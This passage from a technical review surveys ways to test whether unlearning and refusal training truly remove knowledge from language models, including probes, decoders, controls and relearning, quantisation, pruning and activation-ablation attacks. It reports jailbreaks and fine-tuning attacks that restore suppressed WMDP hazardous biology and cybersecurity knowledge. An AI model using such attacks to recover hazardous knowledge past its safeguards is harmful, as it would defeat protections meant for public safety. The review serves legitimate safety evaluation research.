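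Some evidence favours the second explanation. The model that failed when "SARS-CoV-2" appeared among the options had the knowledge but could not use it, although unlearning caused that failure. In Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model Haller and colleagues tested, the flexible probe got worse on simple statements much faster than the model's own true-or-false judgements. The probe's decline therefore probably overstates what the model had lost.

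There is also evidence for the first explanation. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier findings that models trained on several paraphrases of a fact can use it more reliably in new prompts. If wording mattered only when the model read the question, the number of paraphrases in training should make little difference. Haller and colleagues also found that separation declined about as fast on questions the model had answered correctly in their normal form, but both explanations predict that.

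Rewriting an odd statement in plain English and asking again would not show which explanation is right, because the model should do better under either one. A better test would control how the model learns the facts. An experimenter could teach one model two sets of invented facts, one in ordinary word order and the other in inverted word order, with equal practice on each, and then ask about both sets in both orders. If inverted questions are just harder to connect with stored knowledge, the model should do worse on them by about the same amount for both sets. If the knowledge is tied to its wording, the model should do best on each set when the questions use the word order in which it learned that set.

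## Reading facts from a model's internal activations

A tester can also ignore the model's answer and look for the fact in the activations that lead up to it. If a model has learned to say "I don't know" about an author's birthplace, its activations when it processes her name may still depend on where she was born, and a probe trained on other authors may be able to predict her birthplace from them. The tester must check that the probe hasn't learned the answer from its own training data.

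### How to fit a probe

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, probed for answers that models normally refuse to give. The steps below follow their procedure, except that they choose the layer on separate data:

1. Pick one attribute, such as year of birth, and many people or things that have it. The answers are the probe's labels.
2. Write a prompt that names each item but contains no clue to the answer. Shrivastava and Holtzman used "This document describes", followed by the name.
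3. Run the model and record the activation vector at the last token in every layer. Attention only looks backwards, so the last token is the only position that can draw on the whole prompt.
4. Divide the items into training, validation and test sets, and keep related items together.
5. Fit a probe for each layer on the training set, and use the validation set to choose the layer.
6. Score the chosen probe once, on the test set.

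For numerical answers, the usual linear probe is ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y$$

Here $A$ has a row for each training item and a column for each number in the activation vector, $y$ holds the labels and $I$ is the identity matrix. $\hat{w}$ is a list of weights, and the prediction for a new item is the sum of its activations multiplied by those weights. $\lambda$ controls the penalty on large weights. For example, if the vector had only one number, and three items had activations of −1, 0 and 1 and labels of −2, 0 and 2, the weight would be $4/2 = 2$ without a penalty and $4/(2+2) = 1$ with $\lambda = 2$.

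The penalty matters because activation vectors are long. With 200 training items and 4,000 numbers per item, an unpenalised linear probe can usually fit any labels exactly, even random ones, so only its performance on the test items is informative. Shrivastava and Holtzman score their probes by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions and labels lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A correlation of 0.8 means the predictions account for 64% of the variation in the labels.

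The safest way to test unlearning is to train the probe on retained authors and test it on forgotten ones, as Dorna and colleagues did with their decoder. This method can miss facts the model still stores, because unlearning may have moved the forgotten authors' activations to a region where the probe no longer works.

### Decoding the middle layers into words

A tester can also turn a middle layer's activations into text with a technique often called the logit lens. The layer's vectors are the same length as the last layer's, so the tester can feed them straight into the model's output step and see which tokens score highest. The technique involves no training, so it can't learn answers from the tester. But middle layers may encode information differently from the last one, and then the output is nonsense even when the information is there.

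Reisizadeh and colleagues deal with this by training a separate output step for each layer. They start with a copy of the model's own output step and train it on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget set. They then look at what it writes in response to the remaining 20% of the questions.

In one of their examples, a Llama-2-7B model had learned a set of BBC news articles and then undergone unlearning with NPO. They asked it in which year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. Models unlearned with two other methods also gave the wrong year, while their layer-28 decoders gave 2005.

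However, John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never seen the article could have inferred the year. The decoder for Llama-2-7B also has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is enough to learn a lot from the training questions. On TOFU, a random split would put about 16 of the 20 questions about each forgotten author in the training set.

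The decoders recovered forgotten material from several layers of nearly every unlearned model, on TOFU, the news articles and WMDP. Reisizadeh and colleagues' main results don't include a model never trained on this material, so it is unclear how much of it came from the decoders themselves.

### Separating the model's knowledge from the probe's

A probe can score well because it has learned the answers, because it picks up the wording of the prompt, or because the model encodes the fact. Each control in the table removes something the probe might be relying on.

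| Control | What a high score on it would mean |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels before training the probe | The test leaks answers, or is too small for its scores to mean much |
| Probe for a difference between two texts that the model has never memorised | Wording alone can produce a high score |
| Probe a randomly initialised network | The words in the prompt are enough, even without any training |
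| Probe a never-exposed model | The prompt, the probe's training data or the model's other knowledge can supply the answer |

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used all four in different experiments. To test whether activations carry a general sign that a model has memorised a passage, they took texts that small models can recite, mostly software licences, and wrote a paraphrase of each that the models couldn't recite. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the paraphrases, leaving out one pair at a time, and tested it on that pair.

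In the last layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, the probe was 99.2% accurate. Its accuracy was 54.9% with shuffled labels and 45.5% when it had to tell one set of paraphrases from another. In larger models, it told the two sets of paraphrases apart much more accurately, reaching roughly 70% in the middle of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B. A tester without this control would therefore have mistaken differences in wording for memorisation.

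Rupa and Andy therefore subtract the accuracy on the two sets of paraphrases from the accuracy on memorised text. With seven pairs of texts, the difference averaged 0.323 across the layers of Pythia-70M, but it averaged 0.188 in a copy with random weights, which had memorised nothing. A random network still turns different words into different activations, and this alone produced more than half of the average difference. The last layer is better evidence, because the difference there was 0.241 in the trained model and slightly below zero in the random one.

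Goel and colleagues ran the never-exposed control on TOFU. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the residual information about forget-set membership was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. It was 0.002 bits in a model retrained without the forget set, so the classifiers were not just recognising the fictional authors' names.

This measures membership and not the facts themselves, but it helped predict which models were vulnerable to attacks. Its correlation with the success of a fine-tuning attack was 0.60 to 0.71 in three model families. For an attack that deletes one direction from the activations, it was 0.45 to 0.56.

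### Predicting refused answers from neutral sentences

Shrivastava and Holtzman asked three refusal-trained models (Yi-6B-Chat and two versions of Gemma 2) about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. The questions covered estimates the models often refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation.

They used two jailbreaks to get answers, one with five worked examples and one that told the model to play an unfiltered character. They took the first number in each reply as the label and dropped the items on which the jailbreak failed. The probe had to predict that number from the model's activations on the neutral phrase "This document describes" followed by the name. Many of the questions have no reliable true answer, so the probe succeeds when it matches the jailbroken model's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

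The correlation for a country's average IQ exceeded 0.8 across the models. For occupations, the larger Gemma model reached about 0.7 on most attributes and over 0.9 on some, while the two smaller models did considerably worse. Results were also weaker for political figures and invented names. These scores are all somewhat inflated because Shrivastava and Holtzman report results from the layer that did best on the test items.

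The neutral sentence doesn't mention IQ, so the model's activations must contain something that predicts the number it gives for a country under a jailbreak. This could be the number itself, or it could be related information, such as how rich the country is, that the jailbroken model uses to make up an IQ when asked.

Their second experiment is stronger evidence that refusal training leaves information in place. They trained probes on the pretrained versions of the models, which answer such questions without a jailbreak, and applied them unchanged to the refusal-trained versions. For many attributes, especially those of countries, these probes predicted the jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained on the refusal-trained model. Because the transferred probes were not trained on that model's activations or jailbroken answers, the two versions must encode some of the same information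 in much the same way. The probes often failed to transfer for political figures and invented names.

Shrivastava and Holtzman suggest that the model may be inventing some answers to suit the jailbreak, in cases where probes predict those answers much better from the jailbreak prompt's activations than from the neutral sentence's. They tested this by fitting new probes to the activations produced by the jailbreak prompts. With the worked examples, correlations rose by more than 0.1 for almost every attribute. With the role-play, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. The largest rise was for the weight of people in different occupations, in the smaller Gemma model. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the probe fitted to the neutral sentence must have captured almost nothing about those answers.

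The model might also be looking up a stored answer only when asked. At the end of the jailbreak prompt, the model is about to write the number, so its activations there should predict the number wherever it came from. Comparing the two jailbreaks would help distinguish stored estimates from improvised ones. A stored estimate should lead to similar numbers for the same occupation under both jailbreaks, while improvised numbers should depend more on the prompt. The invented names are a useful baseline because the model can't have learned anything about those people.

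Shrivastava and Holtzman lean towards the view that the models store these beliefs, because the probes transferred and because of a second test. They asked the models to compare up to 15,000 pairs of items, such as which of two occupations has the higher average IQ, and used the answers to rank the items. In the larger Gemma model, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and this ranking was above 0.7 for the IQ of occupations and the share of women in them. The models needed a jailbreak for this task too, but they didn't have to produce a number.

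To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, an experimenter has to change the activations and see what happens to the output, because a correlation can't show this. Rupa and Andy did this with their memorisation probe on Pythia-70M by deleting the direction it relied on in one layer. The probe's advantage there fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts, with each token at most about 11% less likely on average. So a probe can find a real pattern that has little to do with how the model produces its answer.

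### A perfect probe score and a secret that came back

Rupa and Andy's most striking result comes from a toy model with about 810,000 weights. They trained it to complete a sentence with a secret, such as the code 88492, and then applied five unlearning methods. The table shows the probability the model assigns to the secret, its perplexity on other text (lower means better prediction), and the accuracy of a probe that separates the secret text from a control.

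| Method | Probability of the secret | Perplexity on other text | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.39 | 100% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.000 | 382.2 | 100% |
| NPO | 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4.8 | 100% |
| SimNPO | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 | 100% |
| RMU | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 403.3 | 100% |
| Refusal tuning | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.7 | 100% |

Four of the methods appear to have hidden the secret and none appears to have removed it, but the probe only distinguishes one piece of text from another and doesn't output the code. The model also has only one secret, so the probe can't be tested on another. Rupa and Andy call the probe "saturated by construction".

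In one check, the probe perfectly separated two texts that were identical except that one ended in 88492 and the other in 12345. A model produces identical activations for identical text, so the probe must have depended on the digits in the prompt. When Rupa and Andy blanked out the model's input vectors for the secret's characters, the probe's accuracy fell to 50%. The probe would probably also have scored 100% on a model that had never been exposed to the secret.

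They also retrained the toy model after editing its attention weights to suppress the secret. They counted the secret as recovered once its probability passed 0.90. Training on the secret recovered it in one step. Training on background text that didn't contain the secret never recovered it, and the secret's probability was still below 0.0026 after 50 steps. In a randomly initialised network trained on the same background text, the probability stayed below 0.016.

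Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns after one training step was never removed. But the training text contained the secret, so its quick return supports their conclusion only if a model never exposed to the secret would have needed more steps, and they didn't test one. Their table also lists two steps for the unedited model, which could already recite the secret, so a difference of a step or two means little. Training on background text, which could not have supplied the secret, did not bring it back.

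A version of the toy model with nine secrets provides much better evidence, because it includes a model that was never exposed to the secrets. Rupa and Andy trained a "teacher" on the same sentence openings with a new random ending every time, so it had no fixed secret to memorise. They then trained the model that knew the secrets to imitate the teacher's outputs. The imitating model's probability of giving a secret fell from 0.98 to 0.000026, and its perplexity on other text barely changed.

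This time the probe had to classify a secret left out of its training. It got 92.2% right on the imitating model and at most 66.1% on the teacher, so the imitator had kept some information from its earlier training that the teacher lacked. That information shows which sentences the model had once memorised, but not whether the codes themselves survive. To test that, an experimenter could give a model several hundred secret codes and train a probe to predict a code's first digit from the sentence opening. On codes left out of the probe's training, guessing would get about 10% right.

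### Measuring how tightly activations cluster

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that needs neither a trained probe nor an attack. They reason that mentioning Harry Potter should shift a model's activations in a consistent direction if the model has stored knowledge about him, whereas an unfamiliar name should shift them in scattered directions.

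For each question and answer about a subject, they write an anonymous version in which, for example, Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden. They average the activations over each text and subtract:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

Here $h(q_i)$ is the average for the real text and $h(a_i)$ the average for the anonymous one. They divide these differences into ten batches, average each batch and scale the result to length 1, which gives ten directions $\hat{d}_1, \dots, \hat{d}_{10}$. One of their main scores is the average squared distance between two of them:

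$$\text{scatter} = \frac{1}{90}\sum_{b \ne b'} \lVert \hat{d}_b - \hat{d}_{b'} \rVert^2$$

The score is 0 if all ten directions are the same and 2 if they are all at right angles.

Across ten models, Harry Potter always had a lower score than TOFU's invented authors. The difference was large for Llama-2-7B (0.80 against 1.54) and tiny for Qwen2.5-14B (1.12 against 1.15). However, the Harry Potter questions repeatedly name the same few characters, and each is always replaced by the same substitute. A random sample of 100 TOFU questions would cover nearly 80 authors, each with a different substitute. Repeating the same swap should make the resulting differences line up even in a model that knows nothing about either subject. Peleg and colleagues got similar results for Star Wars, but it also has a recurring cast. A fairer comparison would use an invented series of novels with a recurring cast.

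The texts also include the answers, so the score measures how the model reacts to a stated fact, not whether it could have supplied that fact.

Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and compared the clustering with the success of several attacks. One attack places five questions and answers on the same subject before the test question. Another optimises the prompt, and a third steers the activations. The table gives rank correlations over 44 or 45 unlearned models. Entropy is higher when vectors spread over more directions.

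| Measure | Worked examples | Optimised prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter, as defined above | −0.51 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the activations | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| Entropy of the differences $\Delta v$ | −0.22 | +0.22 | +0.48 |

More scatter correlated with less recovery from worked examples, while higher entropy correlated with more recovery from the other two attacks. Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples need one coherent direction that they can revive, whereas a search or a steering vector may have more to exploit when the activations are spread out. They say they inferred this from the correlations and haven't tested it.

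The change of direction is less clear because it mostly comes from switching measures. The scatter score had almost no relationship with the optimised prompts or with steering. When Peleg and colleagues examined single layers, their strongest result for optimised prompts was a correlation of −0.85 with another scatter measure. This is the same direction as for worked examples, though the result is based on 11 models.

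The results for optimised prompts are also hard to trust. The search rewarded prompts that made the model write the beginning of the correct answer, so the prompts could supply the answer themselves. The attack scored zero on all nine tests of the original models, even though they knew the material, and at least 80% on all eight RMU models with results. Its scores therefore don't measure how much knowledge is left after unlearning.

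Only the link with worked examples was both statistically significant and stable when Peleg and colleagues left out one model at a time. The scatter score may therefore be a quick way to choose which unlearned models to attack first, but a correlation of −0.51 is too weak to judge a model secure without attacking it.

### Why a failed probe does not show removal

RMU is the best example of a method that performs well on probe tests without removing the knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues report that Li and colleagues' linear probes recovered little from any layer of an RMU model. RMU also left the least information of the five methods Goel and colleagues compared. But an optimised prompt restored most of the accuracy that Zephyr lost on WMDP's biology questions after RMU.

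The likely reason is that a probe on an ordinary question reads only the activations that RMU has disrupted, while the weights still contain the information needed to answer. A jailbreak can restore the answer by preventing the disruption. The early experiments in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* fit this explanation. Paraphrases, translations and added examples did little against RMU, but altering keywords so that they split into unusual tokens helped somewhat and led to the stronger attack.

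A tester should therefore repeat the probe with the jailbreak in place, and run it with the same prompt on a model that was never exposed to the facts. The probe also needs a positive control, such as the original model or one that has only learned to refuse.

A different kind of probe may recover facts that a linear probe misses. Zephyr scored 31.2% on the multiple-choice questions after RMU, compared with 41.6% after SimNPO and 42.5% after NPO. But when Reisizadeh and colleagues trained decoders to write out the answers, they recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two. They point out that a model can fail a multiple-choice test only because unlearning has disrupted how it ranks the answer letters. However, the decoders had been trained on hazardous answers, and the language model that graded their output gave partial credit, so some of the recovered information may have come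 from the decoders.

A probe accuracy of zero can show that information remains. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M so that a linear probe could no longer separate memorised texts from paraphrases. A new probe then got every test item wrong in the last layer. Reversing its answers would give 100% accuracy, so an auditor who recorded 0% as complete erasure would be wrong. Rupa and Andy therefore report the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger.

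This correction has to apply to the control as well, because it raises the score of even a probe with no information. They calculate that such a probe would average 65.6% after the correction with seven pairs of texts. When they shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, one run in twenty reached about 93%, so tests this small can't distinguish weak traces from luck.

Developers can also train a model to defeat a particular probe. Rupa and Andy's method acted on the activations at the last token, and a linear probe that averaged over all the tokens still scored up to 95.5%. When they also trained against averaged activations, the linear probe's score fell to about 55% in the middle layers, but a non-linear probe still reached 78.9%.

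Reisizadeh and colleagues likewise trained a model against their own decoders. On TOFU, their measure of leakage across 64 sampled answers fell only from 84.3 to 73.7. A developer who has used a probe in training should therefore have someone else audit the model using a type of probe that the training didn't target.

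## Retraining the model or altering its weights

Retraining changes a model's weights, so it may restore access to a forgotten fact or teach the fact again. Testers can tell these apart only if they choose the training data carefully.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed an experiment in which the training data can't supply the tested answers. They collected facts that give no clues to one another, divided them into five groups of 157, and followed four steps:

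1. Apply unlearning to all the facts.
2. Retrain the unlearned model on four of the groups, which contain 628 facts.
3. Test it on the 157 facts in the remaining group.
4. Put the original model through the same retraining and the same test.

Unlearning may have trained the model to withhold facts of this kind in general. Retraining it on 628 of them should reverse this. If the model then also recalls the other 157, they must still have been in its weights.

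The result is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

If the unlearned model scores 54% after retraining and the original scores 60%, the recovery rate is 90%. The original is also retrained because practice with the question format can raise any model's score.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three kinds of fact that it had learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. These were the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU grouped by subject, and the 785 of 3,260 WMDP questions that remained after strict filtering for near-duplicates. They tested unlearning by RMU, by gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and by training on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences, while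 the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. This mismatch should have made recovery harder, since Feng and colleagues found that models tend to recover with fewer examples when the two formats match.

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, retraining recovered most of the unlearned dates.

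The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates how much the model has recovered. If the original model scores 65% on four-option questions, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 25/65, or 38%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 57%, so the model would have regained about 80% of the original's advantage over guessing. That is still a large recovery, but testers should report the raw accuracies as well as the ratio.

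### Facts added by fine-tuning

The result was different for facts the model had learned only recently. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied the same unlearning methods. The recovery rate was again high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods.

That is close to 31.2%, the best score Deeb and Roger got when they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays. Guessing would get only ten fewer questions right on average, and choosing the best of many training settings could easily produce that difference.

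Deeb and Roger also ran a positive control for this attack. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half still contained the facts. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on other birthdays. The attack can therefore find birthdays that unlearning has hidden, which makes its failure in the ordinary case more meaningful. It could still miss facts hidden in some other way.

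Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easy to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts, such as TOFU, may make unlearning look more effective than it is on facts from pretraining. They tried only one set of invented facts, though, and small errors in the data changed the result. An earlier version accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and with that version retraining did recover the forgotten facts.

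### Recovery from a few examples

Deeb and Roger's attack uses hundreds of facts, but some models recover after far less training. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, five examples from the forget set raised the accuracy of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU from 29.9% to 62.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%, so the share of lost accuracy that came back was

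$$\frac{62.4 - 29.9}{64.4 - 29.9} = \frac{32.5}{34.5} \approx 94\%$$

The experiment used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The model trained on the five examples one at a time, in three passes, for a total of 15 updates. Five research abstracts can't contain the answers to hundreds of test questions, but training on ten examples from the retain set, which covers general biology, is a clearer test.

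The table compares the two attacks on three versions of Zephyr. The last version is the refusal-trained model that served as a positive control for the optimised prompts. Each percentage in brackets is the share of lost accuracy that the attack restored.

| Model | Before the attack | Five forget-set examples | Ten retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% (94%) | 61.6% (92%) |
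| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% (51%) | 52.7% (66%) |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.3% (81%) | 57.0% (80%) |

RMU was easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training. NPO was harder to reverse at first, but after training on 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models had returned to the original accuracy. A tester who stopped at ten examples might have concluded that NPO had removed a third of the knowledge.

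The comparison between methods is not entirely fair. The RMU model was trained on ordinary text, while the other two were trained on multiple-choice questions, so part of their improvement may have come from practice with the format. A thousand biology examples could also teach a model something relevant to the test.

### Retraining on loosely related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) train the model on text that is related to the forgotten material but doesn't contain the tested answers.

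In one test, they trained Llama-2-7B until it could recite a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, applied unlearning, and then retrained it on general facts about the main characters that GPT-4 had written. The retrained model reproduced much more of the passage than the unlearned one, especially when the unlearning method was gradient ascent or NPO. Those facts couldn't supply the novel's exact sentences, so the wording must have come from the weights.

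Their results on WMDP are harder to interpret. They retrained unlearned versions of Zephyr on general paragraphs related to 15 of the questions, then had a language model grade written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.92 for the original model, 1 after unlearning with NPO, and 5.08 after retraining. But the unlearned models often wrote garbled text, so some of the improvement may reflect fluency rather than knowledge, especially since the grader rewarded relevant answers and had no fixed answer key.

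A toy experiment shows more clearly how related text can bring back a fact. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of common first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it forget them. They retrained it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony" so that "Mark" never appeared. After 17 steps, the model produced the pair in every test if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and never if only once. The last result suggests that the retraining alone doesn't teach a model to write "Mark" after "Anthony".

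How closely the text was related also mattered. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

### Retraining on text with the same sentence structure

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that when retraining on related text undoes unlearning, similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject.

Researchers trained a model on TOFU's invented authors, made it forget ten of them, and tested whether it could name an author from a date and place of birth. They compared two sets of retraining data. One contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where a named author was born. The other asked for full names, as the test did, but only about authors the model had not been made to forget.

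The questions about other authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though only the latter contained those names. Nobody could guess an invented author's full name from a birthday, so the names must still have been in the weights. With only ten authors, there can't have been many test questions, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

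TOFU's answers to these questions nearly all begin with something like "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues measured the model's loss, which is higher for less probable text, separately for this phrase and for the name. As unlearning continued, the loss rose faster on the phrase than on the name, so the model had mostly learned not to begin the sentence. Training on the same sentence about other people made the phrase likely again, and the model then produced the name.

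Yoon and colleagues make a less complete case that the subject matter of the training text is unimportant. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, closely related text restored the most knowledge, but the related datasets were larger and so gave the model more training. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of training steps and took the best result reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. On one test about Harry Potter, even the Latin filler text "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

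They attribute this to similar structure, using a score based on how many character changes it takes to turn one text into the other. The filler scored 0.18 and the Harry Potter text 0.19. But Latin filler has no meaningful sentence structure in common with English questions, so scores this low probably reflect chance overlap. A simpler explanation is that the unlearning was so shallow that almost any training would undo it.

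### Rounding and deleting weights

Quantisation rounds a model's weights and adds no facts to it. Developers often use it to make models smaller and cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that it can also undo unlearning. Models unlearned with methods that try to preserve their other abilities retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values.

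The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the text of BBC news articles and Harry Potter novels, where 100 is a perfect match. Each unlearning method appears in two versions, one that also trains on the retain set and one that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 4 bits | Harry Potter, full precision | Harry Potter, 4 bits |
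|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 18.5 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, close predictions | 14.1 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.3 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO, close predictions | 16.6 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 70.9 |

The retrained model, in the second row, got slightly worse after rounding, so rounding does not simply make models better at this task. Three of the four unlearned models regained most of the Harry Potter text. On the news articles, those three scored almost the same as the rounded original.

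Rounding to $N$ bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step size:

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 for 4 bits and about 1.56 for 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 0.1. If weights are spread evenly between the steps, this change has a 0.4% chance (0.1/25) of altering the rounded value with 4 bits and about a 6% chance with 8 bits. Unlearning usually makes very small changes to protect the model's other abilities, so 4-bit rounding erases most of them and leaves a model close to the rounded original. Consistent with this explanation, rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

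Rounding can't add information, so this is stronger evidence of suppression than recovery after ordinary retraining is. More sophisticated rounding methods also use some general text to reduce errors, but they gave nearly the same results.

Deleting weights can have a similar effect. *An Adversarial Perspective* removed weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general questions. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 54.0%. The attack used the forget set to choose the weights, so it had some outside information, but that choice could supply the answers to 1,273 questions only very indirectly.

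A related attack on the activations was even more effective. It removed one direction at each layer, calculated from the difference between the original and unlearned models, and restored the RMU model to 64.7%. Because the calculation used the original model, it could have reintroduced some of that model's information. Without the original model, the attack reached at most 54.6%, still a large recovery.

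### Why relearning is so fast

These results suggest that many unlearning methods make small changes that are easy to reverse. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found direct support for this in image classifiers. After unlearning, the classifiers were about 50% accurate on the forgotten images. Training only on the retained images raised this to nearly 100%, while a classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%. The further unlearning had moved the weights from their original values, the less accuracy on the forgotten images recovered.

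*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, from May 2026, gives a more detailed account for language models. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a model's activations vary most from one text to another. A few dominant directions capture most of the variation, and many minor ones the rest.

In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but far less of the changes along minor directions. The paper derives an approximate formula for the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction $k$:

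$$\text{share reversed} \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the amount of variation along the direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 1 for a dominant direction and 0.01 for a minor one, three steps would reverse 95% of the change along the dominant direction and 3% along the minor one.

Different texts share the dominant directions, so training on one set of facts also moves the activations for other facts. This would explain why training on 628 facts in Deeb and Roger's experiment brought back the other 157. The derivation assumes the model is approximately linear during training, so the formula describes the general pattern but doesn't predict it precisely.

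### Methods that resist relearning

If changes along dominant directions are easy to reverse, unlearning that avoids them might last longer. The same paper proposes Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. It also tests an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the weight updates instead.

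The table shows accuracy on held-out facts before and after Deeb and Roger's attack. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of the feed-forward networks away from their original directions.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
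| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

With both techniques, accuracy after the attack was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's general knowledge hardly suffered. This is a big improvement on the methods from 2024, but most of it came from CIR. MCU did little on its own, which is surprising if dominant directions are the main cause of the problem. But another comparison supports the theory. When the experimenters removed 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone.

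Other methods target the weakness that an attack exploits. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that the model couldn't succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. After 50 unlearning steps, retraining on similar questions no longer restored any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because it needed fewer steps to forget.

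Zhang and colleagues made larger changes to a selected part of the model so that the changes would survive rounding. For one version of gradient ascent, this lowered the Harry Potter score after rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. For another, it lowered the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1% to 0.2%.

The experiments with MCU didn't include jailbreaks or rounding, and a method that makes larger weight changes could defeat rounding without removing the facts.

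### Models trained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues also retrained their filtered models and compared them with an unfiltered model trained with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking suppresses hazardous knowledge by training a model so that hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones.

They first trained the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with little connection to the test. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. WikiText couldn't have taught either kind of model much about the subject, so the difference must come from what was already in the weights.

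O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the hazardous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models were still the most resistant, withstanding more than ten times as much training as the models with safeguards added later. They note that a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo existing safeguards. The gap is very large, although attack settings vary too much for exact comparisons.

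O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents about biological threats that another model had deliberately filled with errors. Training on false information shouldn't teach true facts, yet the models' test scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the test. An unlearned model could improve for the same reason, so retraining tests need a control model that was never exposed to the knowledge, even when the training text is false or irrelevant.

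Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when the models were both trained further and given such a passage.

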